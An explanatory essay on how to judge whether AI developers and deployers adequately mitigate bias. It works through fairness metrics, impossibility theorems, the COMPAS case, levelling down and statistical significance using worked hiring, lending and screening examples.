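# Metrics for judging whether AI developers and deployers are adequately mitigating bias

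## What bias metrics measure, and what "adequate" could mean

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic and unjustified difference in how the system treats or serves groups of people, such as women and men or Black and white applicants. People disagree about which differences are unjustified. Employers use AI to sort job applications, lenders use it to score borrowers and hospitals use it to pick patients for extra care, so a biased system can affect many decisions before anyone notices. No developer can promise a system free of bias, because zero risk is unattainable, as Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) state in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a US government publication. Regulators, auditors, buyers and the public therefore have to judge whether the organisations behind these systems are doing enough to reduce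 bias.

People usually judge whether bias is being adequately mitigated by using bias metrics, which are numbers computed from a system's decisions, errors or outputs and compared across groups. *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how stakeholders assess AI systems, reports that experts have proposed 109 fairness metrics, more than 20 of them in wide use, and that experts tend to favour metrics that are popular and easy to implement. But how easy a metric is to compute has little to do with whether it tracks harm, which is what people are worried about.

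### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

A harm of allocation occurs when a system unfairly denies members of a group an opportunity or resource, such as a job, loan, home or public benefit. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) traces the idea in machine learning to Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, and divides these harms into lost opportunities and economic losses.

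A system causes representational harm when its output itself demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives examples from search engines: a search for "doctor" that returned more images of men than of women, and a search for "Black girls" that returned pornographic websites while a search for "white girls" did not. Nobody lost a job through either search, but such results harm a group's standing in society by worsening what people believe about it.

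Allocative harms are easier to count than representational ones, because lenders record every approval and refusal and there is no similar record of people's beliefs. But the same output can cause both harms. A chatbot that drafts blander reference letters for women expresses a stereotype, and an employer who reads one of those letters may reject the applicant because of it.

Some systems work worse for one group than another, as when speech recognition mishears one accent more often. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), a paper on benchmarks for language models (the systems behind chatbots), uses the term "capability fairness" for performance that is equal across groups, or different for a good reason. It argues for testing this partly because researchers rarely benchmark the real-world disparities that language models cause, and a performance test is easier to build. The paper says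 only that it is reasonable to expect worse performance to lead to harm later on.

### Developers and deployers

The developer designs or trains a system, and the deployer uses it on people. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider". The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as one that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as one that uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) counts sellers, component makers and firms that substantially modify a product as developers, but excludes a company that builds a tool purely for its own use. A bank that builds a credit model purely for its own use would be both a provider and a deployer in the EU, but only a deployer in Colorado.

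The distinction matters for measurement because each party controls different causes of a gap. The developer of a hiring tool chooses the training data and defines what the tool treats as a good candidate. The employer decides where to advertise the job, where to set the cut-off score and whether a recruiter may overrule the result. A developer can test the tool honestly on its own data and find no gap, while an employer with a different pool of applicants can find a large one. Colorado's act reflects this split: in a discrimination case, courts are to assign each party its relative share of the fault, and the developer is liable only where the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for.

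### A gap, an effort and a harm

A gap in a model's outputs, an organisation's effort to reduce it and the harm that people suffer are separate, and any of them can occur without the others. A developer may get a small gap through luck despite being careless, or still have a large one after a year of careful work on a hard problem. The gap that affects people may also differ from the one the developer measured, since recruiters may ignore a tool's advice or follow it more closely for some applicants than for others. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) accordingly separates the model level, where analysts compare outputs, from the system level, where those outputs interact with human decision-makers and an organisation's routines, and it treats model-level results as a preliminary look.

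A metric can also miss a harm because it rests on the wrong quantity. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, discuss a model that US health providers used to choose patients for extra care. The model predicted each patient's future costs as a proxy for need. But Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care, and only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. Someone who checked only how well the model predicted costs could have approved it. The problem was poor construct validity, social scientists' term for how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure.

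*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) borrows four useful terms from safety engineering. An *attribute* is an observable property of a system, such as the share of women it recommends. A *criterion* is the limit within which that attribute should stay. A *hazard* is the condition of being outside that limit, and a *harm* is the adverse experience someone may have as a result. Most bias metrics measure attributes. Combined with a criterion, they can flag a hazard, but showing that the hazard led to harm requires separate evidence.

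Evidence linking bias measurements to harm is scarce. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of ethical qualities in AI from 257 academic papers. Of these, 367 concerned fairness, and 87.5% of the fairness measures assessed the model or its output. Only 213 of the 791 came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. The team found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. They searched mainly computing papers from 2017 to August 2023, so the review offers little evidence about what companies test in private or about the newest language models. A link between measurements and harm may still exist, but anyone who presents a small gap as proof of little harm is relying on a connection that had not been tested in the papers they reviewed.

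### Families of indicator

Selection gaps, error gaps and calibration are all measured using a system's decisions or scores. The other indicators use test questions, rival models, an organisation's records or information about the lives of the people affected.

| Family | What it compares or records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Selection gaps | The share of each group that gets the favourable decision | Whether relevant differences between the groups justify the gap |
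| Error gaps | How often the system is wrong about members of each group | Whether the "right answers" are themselves fair |
| Calibration | Whether a given score means the same probability of the outcome in every group | How many people in each group get a good score |
| Benchmark scores | A model's responses to a standard set of test items | Whether the model behaves the same way in real use |
| Comparison with an alternative | The system's gap beside that of another model or procedure with the same purpose | Whether anyone looked hard for alternatives |
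| Process indicators | Tests run, fixes made, assessments published | Whether the work changed any outcome |
| Measured effects on people | The jobs, loans or care that people actually received | How much of a change the system caused |

### One tool, four verdicts

The metrics can diverge widely, as a hypothetical example shows. A hiring tool screens 1,000 applicants in each of two groups and either recommends each applicant for an interview or does not.

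| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Recommended | 500 | 200 |
| Recommended and qualified | 400 | 160 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here 50% in group A (500 of 1,000) and 20% in group B (200 of 1,000). A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Group B's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4, so the tool does badly by this measure.

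The *true positive rate* is the share of qualified people whom the tool recommends. *Precision* is the share of recommended people who are qualified. Both are 80% in each group (400 of 500 in group A and 160 of 200 in group B). Qualified applicants therefore have the same chance of being recommended in either group, and an employer can trust the tool's recommendations equally for both.

The *false positive rate* is the share of unqualified people whom the tool recommends. Group A has 500 unqualified applicants and the tool recommends 100 of them, or 20%. In group B it recommends 40 of 800, or 5%. So the tool passes on true positive rate and precision, and fails on selection rate and false positive rate. The metrics conflict because the groups have different *base rates*, the share of each group that is truly qualified (50% in A and 20% in B). When base rates differ, an imperfect tool provably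 cannot avoid some conflict of this kind. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) notes that in real systems, too, different metrics can support conflicting conclusions about one model.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the formal versions of these tests. Here, Ŷ is the tool's prediction, Y is the truth and A is the group.

- *Demographic parity* requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A) to be the same in every group, which means equal selection rates.
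- *Equalised odds* requires P(Ŷ = 1 | Y, A) to be the same in every group, both for qualified people (Y = 1) and for unqualified people (Y = 0).
- *Sufficiency*, the family to which calibration belongs, requires P(Y = 1 | Ŷ, A) to be the same in every group.

The tool meets one of the two requirements of equalised odds. It also meets only one of the two requirements of sufficiency, because recommended applicants are equally likely to be qualified in both groups but rejected applicants are not. Of the people it rejected, 100 of 500 in group A were qualified (20%), against 40 of 800 in group B (5%).

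Auditors sometimes turn such figures into a pass or a fail. *Demographic Benchmarking* (Galdon Clavell, González-Sendino and Vazquez, 2025), written by staff at the audit firm Eticas AI, treats a ratio of selection rates between 0.8 and 1.2 as fair, and a difference between -0.1 and 0.1 as fair for three other metrics. The hiring tool passes on the difference in true positive rates (0) but fails on the ratio (0.4), the difference in selection rates (-0.3) and "odds difference" (-0.15), which is the sum of the gaps in false and true positive rates. Because odds difference adds the two gaps together, a tool with gaps of 0.15 and -0.15 would get a perfect 0.

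The effect of an error depends on the setting. In hiring, a false positive benefits an unqualified applicant, and group A gets more of them. When a tool predicts whether someone will commit a new crime, a person may lose their liberty because of a false positive, so the group with the higher false positive rate has reason to complain.

The example also assumes that "qualified" is measured accurately. If it is based on past managers' ratings, and those managers underrated group B, the true positive rates may not be equal. If group B included another 100 qualified people whom the ratings missed and the tool rejected, its true positive rate would be 53% (160 of 300) instead of 80%, and the original figures would not reveal the difference.

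A metric can also improve without making anyone better off. The employer could raise the impact ratio from 0.4 to 0.8 by recommending only 250 people from group A, but nobody in group B would gain an interview. Researchers call this levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting the other.

### Standards of adequacy

The best-known **fixed threshold** is the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The hiring tool's ratio of 0.4 is far below that. Outsiders can check a fixed threshold, and a company cannot easily argue its way around it. But the threshold stays the same whatever the circumstances. To reach 0.8 with group A unchanged, the tool would have to recommend 400 people from group B, where only 200 are qualified. Rismani and colleagues observe that exact parity is rarely feasible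 and that practitioners fall back on judgement or on heuristics such as the four-fifths rule. Ferrara objects that comparing a single figure with a fixed limit raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones.

**Improvement over time.** If last year's version of the tool recommended 150 people from group B and the same 500 from group A, the impact ratio has risen from 0.3 to 0.4, which the developer can cite as progress. This standard is fair to organisations that inherit a bad system, but it is also most lenient towards those that start badly, and it doesn't define how much improvement is enough.

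**Improvement on the human process replaced.** If the recruiters who did the job before the tool recommended 500 people from group A and only 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.2, withdrawing the tool for fairness would halve group B's interviews. That is a strong reason to compare the tool with the recruiters it replaced. The comparison is possible only if the employer kept records of what the recruiters did, and it sets a low bar if they discriminated.

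**The best available alternative.** Suppose another model, at similar cost, would treat group A exactly as before but recommend 225 people from group B, 180 of them qualified. Precision stays at 80%, and 20 more qualified people get an interview. An employer who knew of that model and kept the old one would need to justify the choice, even if the old one had outperformed the recruiters. Yet the better model's impact ratio is still only 0.45, so both models would fail a strict four-fifths threshold. The better model also has a true positive rate of 90% in group B against 80% in group A, and applicants in group A might object to that. This standard ties the gap to effort more closely than the others do, because somebody has to look for the alternative. How long they should look, and how much they should spend, is open to argument.

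"Adequate" could mean that an organisation took **reasonable care**, which is a test of its conduct. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer could earn a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care through steps such as running a risk management programme, completing an impact assessment, reviewing each system every year and offering an appeal. None of the steps in the legislature's summary sets a maximum gap between groups. A diligent organisation could therefore meet the standard despite a persistent gap, and perhaps so could one that did little more than complete the paperwork.

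Colorado never applied the standard, because the legislature replaced the law before it took effect. *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says the change followed criticism that the law's duties would stifle innovation. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, lists the duty of care and the risk management programmes among the protections lost. The new act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It keeps duties of documentation, notice, record-keeping and human review, and leaves existing anti-discrimination law in force.

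On the figures above, the same hiring tool is adequate if judged by its progress or against the recruiters' record, but inadequate if judged against a ratio of 0.8 or the best model available. More data would not settle which test to use, because the choice depends on what an organisation owes to the people it judges and who should bear the consequences of its mistakes. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that disputes over which fairness definition to use are often disputes about values, and that conducting them in mathematics makes them harder to follow for the people with the most at stake.

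## What mathematics says about conflicts between fairness metrics

Fairness metrics gave conflicting results for the hypothetical hiring tool because half of group A was qualified but only a fifth of group B was. In 2016 and 2017, researchers proved that when such base rates differ between groups, no imperfect tool can meet certain combinations of fairness criteria. Some critics reply that a tool can usually come close to meeting them, and that this is usually enough. Others doubt that meeting the criteria reliably helps anyone.

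### The criteria

The hiring tool fails demographic parity (equal selection rates) and equalised odds (equal true and false positive rates). Three further criteria matter here. In their definitions, Ŷ is the tool's yes-or-no decision, Y is the true outcome, A is the candidate's group, and S is the tool's score, if it gives one.

- *Equal opportunity* is the half of equalised odds that concerns qualified people: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A), the true positive rate, is the same in every group. The hiring tool passes.
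- *Predictive parity*: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A), the precision, is the same in every group. The tool passes this too.
- *Calibration*: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) is the same in every group for every score s.

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If one group's accepted applicants mostly score far above the cut-off and the other's only just clear it, precision will be higher in the first group, even though a given score implies the same probability of the predicted outcome in both.

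All five criteria compare groups, so they can miss unfairness to individuals. A model might favour women on one feature and penalise them on another, and Ferrara points out that the two biases can cancel out in the selection rate. *Individual fairness*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed, requires a tool to treat similar people similarly. The formal condition is |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′), where f(x) is person x's chance of a favourable decision and d(x, x′) measures how much two people differ in ways relevant to the task. Somebody has to choose d, and people who disagree about which applicants are equally deserving will also disagree about how to define it.

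*Counterfactual fairness* requires that a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to a different group. In symbols, P(Ŷ(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a), where X is the tool's information about the person and Ŷ(a′) is the decision they would have received as a member of group a′. Changing someone's race in the counterfactual also changes whatever their race affected, such as the school they went to. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* notes that a prediction therefore counts as unfair if any variable it is based on is sensitive to the protected attribute. The test also requires a causal model of how race or sex shaped people's lives, and much of that model will be guesswork.

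### Why unequal base rates force a conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out an identity that links a tool's error rates to its precision. The identity follows from counting people in a group of size N with base rate p.

1. The group contains pN qualified people. The tool recommends a share TPR (the true positive rate) of them, so the number of true positives is TP = TPR × pN.
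2. Precision is PPV = TP ÷ (TP + FP), where FP is the number of false positives. Rearranging gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The group contains (1 − p)N unqualified people, so the false positive rate is FPR = FP ÷ (1 − p)N.

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR**

For group A in the hiring example, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For group B, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from p/(1 − p), which is four times larger in group A. The identity holds regardless of how the tool works, and it would also hold for a human recruiter.

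An employer who wanted equal false positive rates would have to accept worse results on another measure. To lower group A's rate to 5% while keeping precision at 80%, the tool would have to recommend only 20% of group A's qualified applicants, instead of 80%. Alternatively, it could raise group B's rate to 20% by recommending 160 unqualified applicants alongside the 160 qualified ones. Precision in group B would then fall to 50%, and a recruiter who noticed would have a reason to discount the tool's recommendations for that group.

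Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for tools that give probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, 70% truly have the predicted property, and likewise for every other score.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups.
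- *Balance for the negative class*: people who lack it receive the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

The hiring example shows why. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in each group must add up to the number of qualified people in it. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x the average score of unqualified people. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so:

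- Group A: 500x + 500y = 500, or x + y = 1
- Group B: 800x + 200y = 200, or 4x + y = 1

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, meaning that every unqualified applicant scores 0 and every qualified applicant scores 1, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. One is to give everybody the same score, which meets all three fairness conditions but doesn't help anyone choose between applicants.

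Calibration also conflicts with demographic parity for scores, which requires equal average scores across whole groups. A calibrated score's average must match each group's base rate, so it is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves similar impossibility results for cases where an authority hands out resources and measures fairness by how much people benefit.

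### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known real case concerns COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. As Chouldechova recounts, ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. Other researchers showed that the scores were calibrated.

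Both sides were right about the metric they had chosen. Chouldechova examined 6,150 of the defendants, counting any score above 4 out of 10 as high risk. Her figures imply false positive rates of about 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. But COMPAS was also approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at that cut-off.

The base rates explain much of this. In the data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended within two years, against 39% of white defendants, so p/(1 − p) was 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Even with identical precision and true positive rates, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was about 1.9, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova calculated that, to match the white false positive rate while keeping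 precision equal, the tool would have had to fail to flag around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

Unequal error rates can harm defendants even when arithmetic explains them. Suppose a court gives high-risk defendants the maximum sentence and low-risk defendants the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the two groups' average sentences then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum. If the maximum is a year longer than the minimum, the Black defendants among these people serve about two and a half months more on average. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black people, and still 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

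Northpointe therefore defended its scores with a different measure of fairness from the one ProPublica had used to criticise them. A judge needs a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, but a defendant who was never going to reoffend cares more about the chance of wrongly receiving a high score.

### Is close enough good enough?

The theorems concern exact equality, which few practitioners demand. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, examined what happens if the false positive rate, false negative rate and precision may each differ slightly between groups. They formed 32 combinations of a prediction task and a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, from five real datasets covering school exams, loans, diabetes and US census-type data. In 29 of the 32, for at least one selection size, it was possible to select people in a way that met all three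 criteria within a small margin without losing precision. They suggest that a five-point margin allows a solution when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes by 20.

Factors other than the size of the base-rate gap also mattered. In a Ukrainian German-language exam, urban and rural pupils' base rates differed by 18 points and no selection worked. In a US dataset on travel times, the largest difference between racial groups was 21 points, but workable selections existed for anything from 5% to 55% of the population. The travel-time base rates were much closer to 50%, which makes workable selections more likely. Greater precision also helps, and so does selecting fewer people, because a well-calibrated tool is more precise when it picks only its top scorers. Splitting people by race and sex together tends to make a workable selection harder to find, since base rates differ at least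 as much between the smaller groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. Bell and colleagues' findings are compatible with this result and show that "nearly" can include many ordinary cases.

But their result is weaker than it sounds, because they looked for suitable selections using the true outcomes, which no real tool can see in advance, and they leave open how to train a model that would find them. The result also depends on measuring gaps by subtraction rather than by ratio. If the hiring tool's precision rose to 93% in both groups, with true positive rates still at 80%, the false positive rates would fall to 6.0% and 1.5%. These are within five percentage points of each other, but one is still four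 times the other, as before. This may not matter much in hiring, since an unqualified applicant would have only a small chance of being recommended in either group. In criminal justice, a fourfold difference in wrongful detention would be hard to defend even if both rates were small.

### Error rates and the spread of risk

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) argues that designing a system to meet popular fairness criteria can harm the groups those criteria are meant to protect. Error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group, so they can differ even when a decision-maker applies the same sensible standard to everyone.

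Corbett-Davies and colleagues use diabetes screening as their main example. A test is worth having if the patient's risk exceeds the cost of the test divided by the benefit of early treatment. If early treatment is worth 50 times what the test costs, everyone with a risk above 2% should take it. The paper applies a recommended threshold of 1.5% to US health survey data, in which 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes. The threshold selects 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans for screening, which violates demographic parity. The false positive rates also differ, at 79% for Asian Americans and 67% for white Americans.

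A health service could achieve demographic parity, screening 75% of both groups, by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lowering it to 1% for white patients. Both groups would be worse off, because some Asian patients at relatively high risk would go without a test and some white patients at low risk would have one they didn't need. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy that is best for patients violates demographic parity and equal false positive rates. The underlying problem, which economists call inframarginality, is that an error rate averages over everyone in a group, while the fairness of a threshold depends on the people close to it.

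Hiding race from the model does not help here either. Asian patients have diabetes more often than white patients of the same age and body mass index, so a race-blind model underestimates Asian patients' risk. A threshold of 1.5% predicted risk corresponds to an actual risk of about 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Similarly, COMPAS ignored sex, and about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. Stricter rules against the influence of race can be worse. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that in a typical college admissions problem, one causal criterion, path-specific fairness, would require the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their academic record.

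The screening argument is persuasive partly because diabetes screening is an easy case, with enough tests for everybody. But jobs and college places are scarce, and a college may reasonably value the mix of students it admits as well as each student's prospects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept this, and recommend that institutions weigh the consequences of a policy directly instead of imposing a formula.

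The argument also requires good estimates of risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe how a bank could discriminate with calibrated scores. It could estimate risk from an applicant's neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank will refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. An auditor would have to ask what relevant information the bank had left out, because a calibration check would not reveal the problem.

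### Where base rates come from

The theorems take base rates as given, but a recorded base rate may be wrong. Courts and researchers can't observe reoffending directly, for instance, so they rely on arrests or convictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white people who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, particularly for minor drug crimes. Chouldechova raises the same concern about her own findings, citing official figures that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

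Suppose that half of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 90% of reoffenders in the first group and 60% in the second. The recorded base rates are then 45% and 30%. A score calibrated to arrests will make the first group look riskier to judges when it isn't, and an auditor using the same records will confirm that the score is calibrated. The developer might cite the impossibility theorem to excuse unequal error rates, although the true base rates are equal. Developers can partly remedy this by predicting something that officials record more consistently, such as arrests for violent crime.

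Even an accurate base rate can result from injustice. If a smaller share of group B's applicants is qualified because its schools were worse, better record-keeping will not change the figure. Bell and colleagues attribute base-rate differences ultimately to societal biases and conclude that reducing those biases matters as well as improving models. By the identity, if a tool has equal precision and equal true positive rates across groups, its false positive rates converge as the base rates do. But the employer who buys the tool cannot fix the schools, and people disagree about how far the employer should compensate for their effects in the meantime.

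### Delayed effects: when approval does harm

Fairness criteria usually treat a favourable decision as a benefit. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens to people after they receive such a decision. Its main example is a bank that lends according to credit scores.

A borrower's credit score rises if they repay a loan and falls by more if they default. A person with score x repays with probability ρ(x), so the expected change in their score if they get a loan is Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)), where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ is the (negative) effect of defaulting. Someone who is refused a loan keeps the same score, so the expected change in a group's average score is the sum of Δ(x) over its members who get loans, divided by the size of the group.

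In a hypothetical example, repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 100. A loan therefore raises a borrower's score, on average, if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The bank gains $100 from each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default, so it profits, on average, only from borrowers whose chance is above 80%. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

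| Share of group given loans | Lowest chance of repaying among borrowers | Change in group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +7 |
| 50% | 70% | +8.5 |
| 80% | 50% | +1 |
| 90% | 50% | −1.5 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 20% of the small group. Suppose a regulator imposes demographic parity, and the other group is much larger and has more reliable borrowers. The bank will make some unprofitable loans to the small group rather than refuse many profitable ones to the large group, so the small group's lending rate rises towards the large group's. If it settles at 50%, the small group gains. At 80%, the group's average score still rises, but by less than it would have without the rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 90%, the average falls, which they call active harm, because the bank is meeting the criterion by lending to people who will probably be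 worse off for it.

Equal opportunity can cause the same harm. It can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the bank, without a fairness rule, would already approve a larger share of that group's reliable borrowers than of the other group's. Liu and colleagues found settings in which demographic parity helped and equal opportunity harmed, and others in which the reverse was true. In their model, a profit-seeking bank with no fairness rule never causes active harm, because its lending standard is stricter than the borrowers' break-even point.

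That last result is less reassuring than it may seem, because the model assumes that a refusal has no effect on credit score. The harm of being denied a loan therefore appears only as a wider gap between groups. The model also assumes at first that the bank estimates risk correctly. If the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, it lends that group too little, and fairness criteria are more likely to help. Liu and colleagues' experiments with 2003 credit score data matched their theory, but the experiments simulated lending rules and did not follow actual borrowers. They propose choosing a policy by its predicted effect on the disadvantaged group's scores, within a limit on the bank's lost profit. This would target the benefit directly, but it depends on someone being able to predict that benefit.

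### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes how a fairness metric can be met without benefiting anyone. Its example is an imaginary tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in white patients.

Suppose a tool for predicting cancer flags 85% of future cancers in white patients and 70% in Black patients. Its developers lower the threshold for flagging Black patients until it catches 78% of their cancers. They stop there because going further would produce too many false alarms. They could close the remaining seven-point gap by making the tool less sensitive for white patients, but it would then miss another 70 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, without helping any Black patients.

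This can happen without any developer intending it. Equal opportunity requires the true positive rates to match but doesn't specify the level, so 78% in both groups satisfies it as well as 85% does. Developers usually pick the most accurate model among those whose rates are close enough. The way to equalise the rates that loses the least accuracy is to change the decisions the model is least sure about, and those exist in both groups. The chosen model therefore flags more borderline patients in the worse-off group and fewer in the better-off group.

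Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In the examples they report, the software narrowed the gap between groups by improving results for the disadvantaged group and worsening them for the advantaged one. They also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on computer vision, where most fairness methods improved equal opportunity but lowered the average true positive rate of every group.

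The toolkit results are less damning than the computer vision ones, because the disadvantaged group did gain. Whether the other group's loss was needless depends on the setting. If an employer has 100 interviews to offer, giving more to one group means giving fewer to the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues exclude such cases from their criticism and object to losses that benefit nobody, as in the cancer example.

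Auditors cannot tell improvement from levelling down by the size of the gap alone, so they need each group's rates before and after a change. Mittelstadt and colleagues also propose replacing equality with a minimum, such as a rule that the tool must catch at least 80% of cancers in every group. If a group is below the minimum, the developer can comply only by improving that group's results. Someone has to choose the minimum, though, and reaching it may mean more false alarms. The rule also allows large gaps between groups that are above the minimum.

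### Choosing a metric by who bears the error

No tool can satisfy every fairness metric, so organisations have to choose among them. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* points out that each choice rests on assumptions about which errors matter and to whom. A sensible first step is to ask what happens to a person when the tool is wrong about them.

| Use | The error to worry about most | Who bears it | Metric to compare |
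|---|---|---|---|
| Detaining defendants before trial | Rating a safe person as high risk | The defendant, who loses their liberty | False positive rate |
| Screening for cancer | Missing a patient who will fall ill | The patient, who goes untreated | True positive rate |
| Choosing pupils for extra tutoring | Passing over a pupil who needs help | The pupil, who may fail the year | True positive rate, perhaps with selection rate |
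| Giving a judge or doctor a risk score | A score that means different things in different groups | Whichever group the score overstates or understates | Calibration |
| Lending | Refusing a reliable borrower, or lending to someone who will default | The borrower in both cases, and the bank in both | Both error rates, and what happens to borrowers afterwards |

The same tool may need different metrics depending on how its scores are used. Chouldechova notes that some US agencies use reoffending scores to direct support to people with high scores. A false positive then does the defendant little harm, and the more harmful error is a low score for someone who needed support.

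Demographic parity makes the most sense where there is a reason to share an opportunity equally, or where nobody trusts the records of who is qualified. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and university admissions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

Mathematics cannot settle how to weigh an error that harms one person against an error that harms another. In criminal justice, a false negative may lead to a new victim, while a false positive may jail someone who would have done no harm. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false positive. If a missed reoffender counts as r times as bad as a wrongly detained defendant, the court should detain anyone whose risk exceeds 1/(1 + r). The threshold is 28% when r is 2.6 and about 6% when r is 15. The lower threshold would put a large majority of the Broward County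 defendants in jail if their scores were even a rough guide to their risk. Choosing r therefore requires a judgement about how much freedom to take from some people for the safety of others.

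## When a measured gap between groups can be trusted

An organisation has to compute any bias metric from a limited number of people, often without knowing which group each person belongs to. With only a few dozen applicants, a measured gap may be due to chance, and even with a million it may be wrong if an analyst had to guess the applicants' race.

### Size and significance

The four-fifths rule concerns how large a gap is, while a significance test concerns how easily chance could have produced it. For selection rates, the usual test is the pooled two-sample z-test:

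**z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of a chance gap between groups with the same underlying rate. For such groups, z would be below −1.96 or above 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so analysts conventionally call a gap statistically significant when z is that extreme.

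The rule and the test can disagree in both directions, as two imaginary employers show.

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in each group | 50 | 5,000 |
| Selection rates | 50% and 38% | 50% and 42% |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| z | 1.2 | 8.0 |
| 95% interval for the difference | −7 to 31 points | 6 to 10 points |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.48 to 1.19 | 0.80 to 0.88 |

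The small employer selected 25 people from one group and 19 from the other, so p is 44 ÷ 100, or 0.44. The bottom of the fraction is √(0.44 × 0.56 × 2/50) = 0.099, and z is 0.12 ÷ 0.099 = 1.2. This employer fails the four-fifths rule, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 23% of the time. The large employer passes the rule, but chance does not plausibly explain its gap, and the second group received 400 fewer places than the first.

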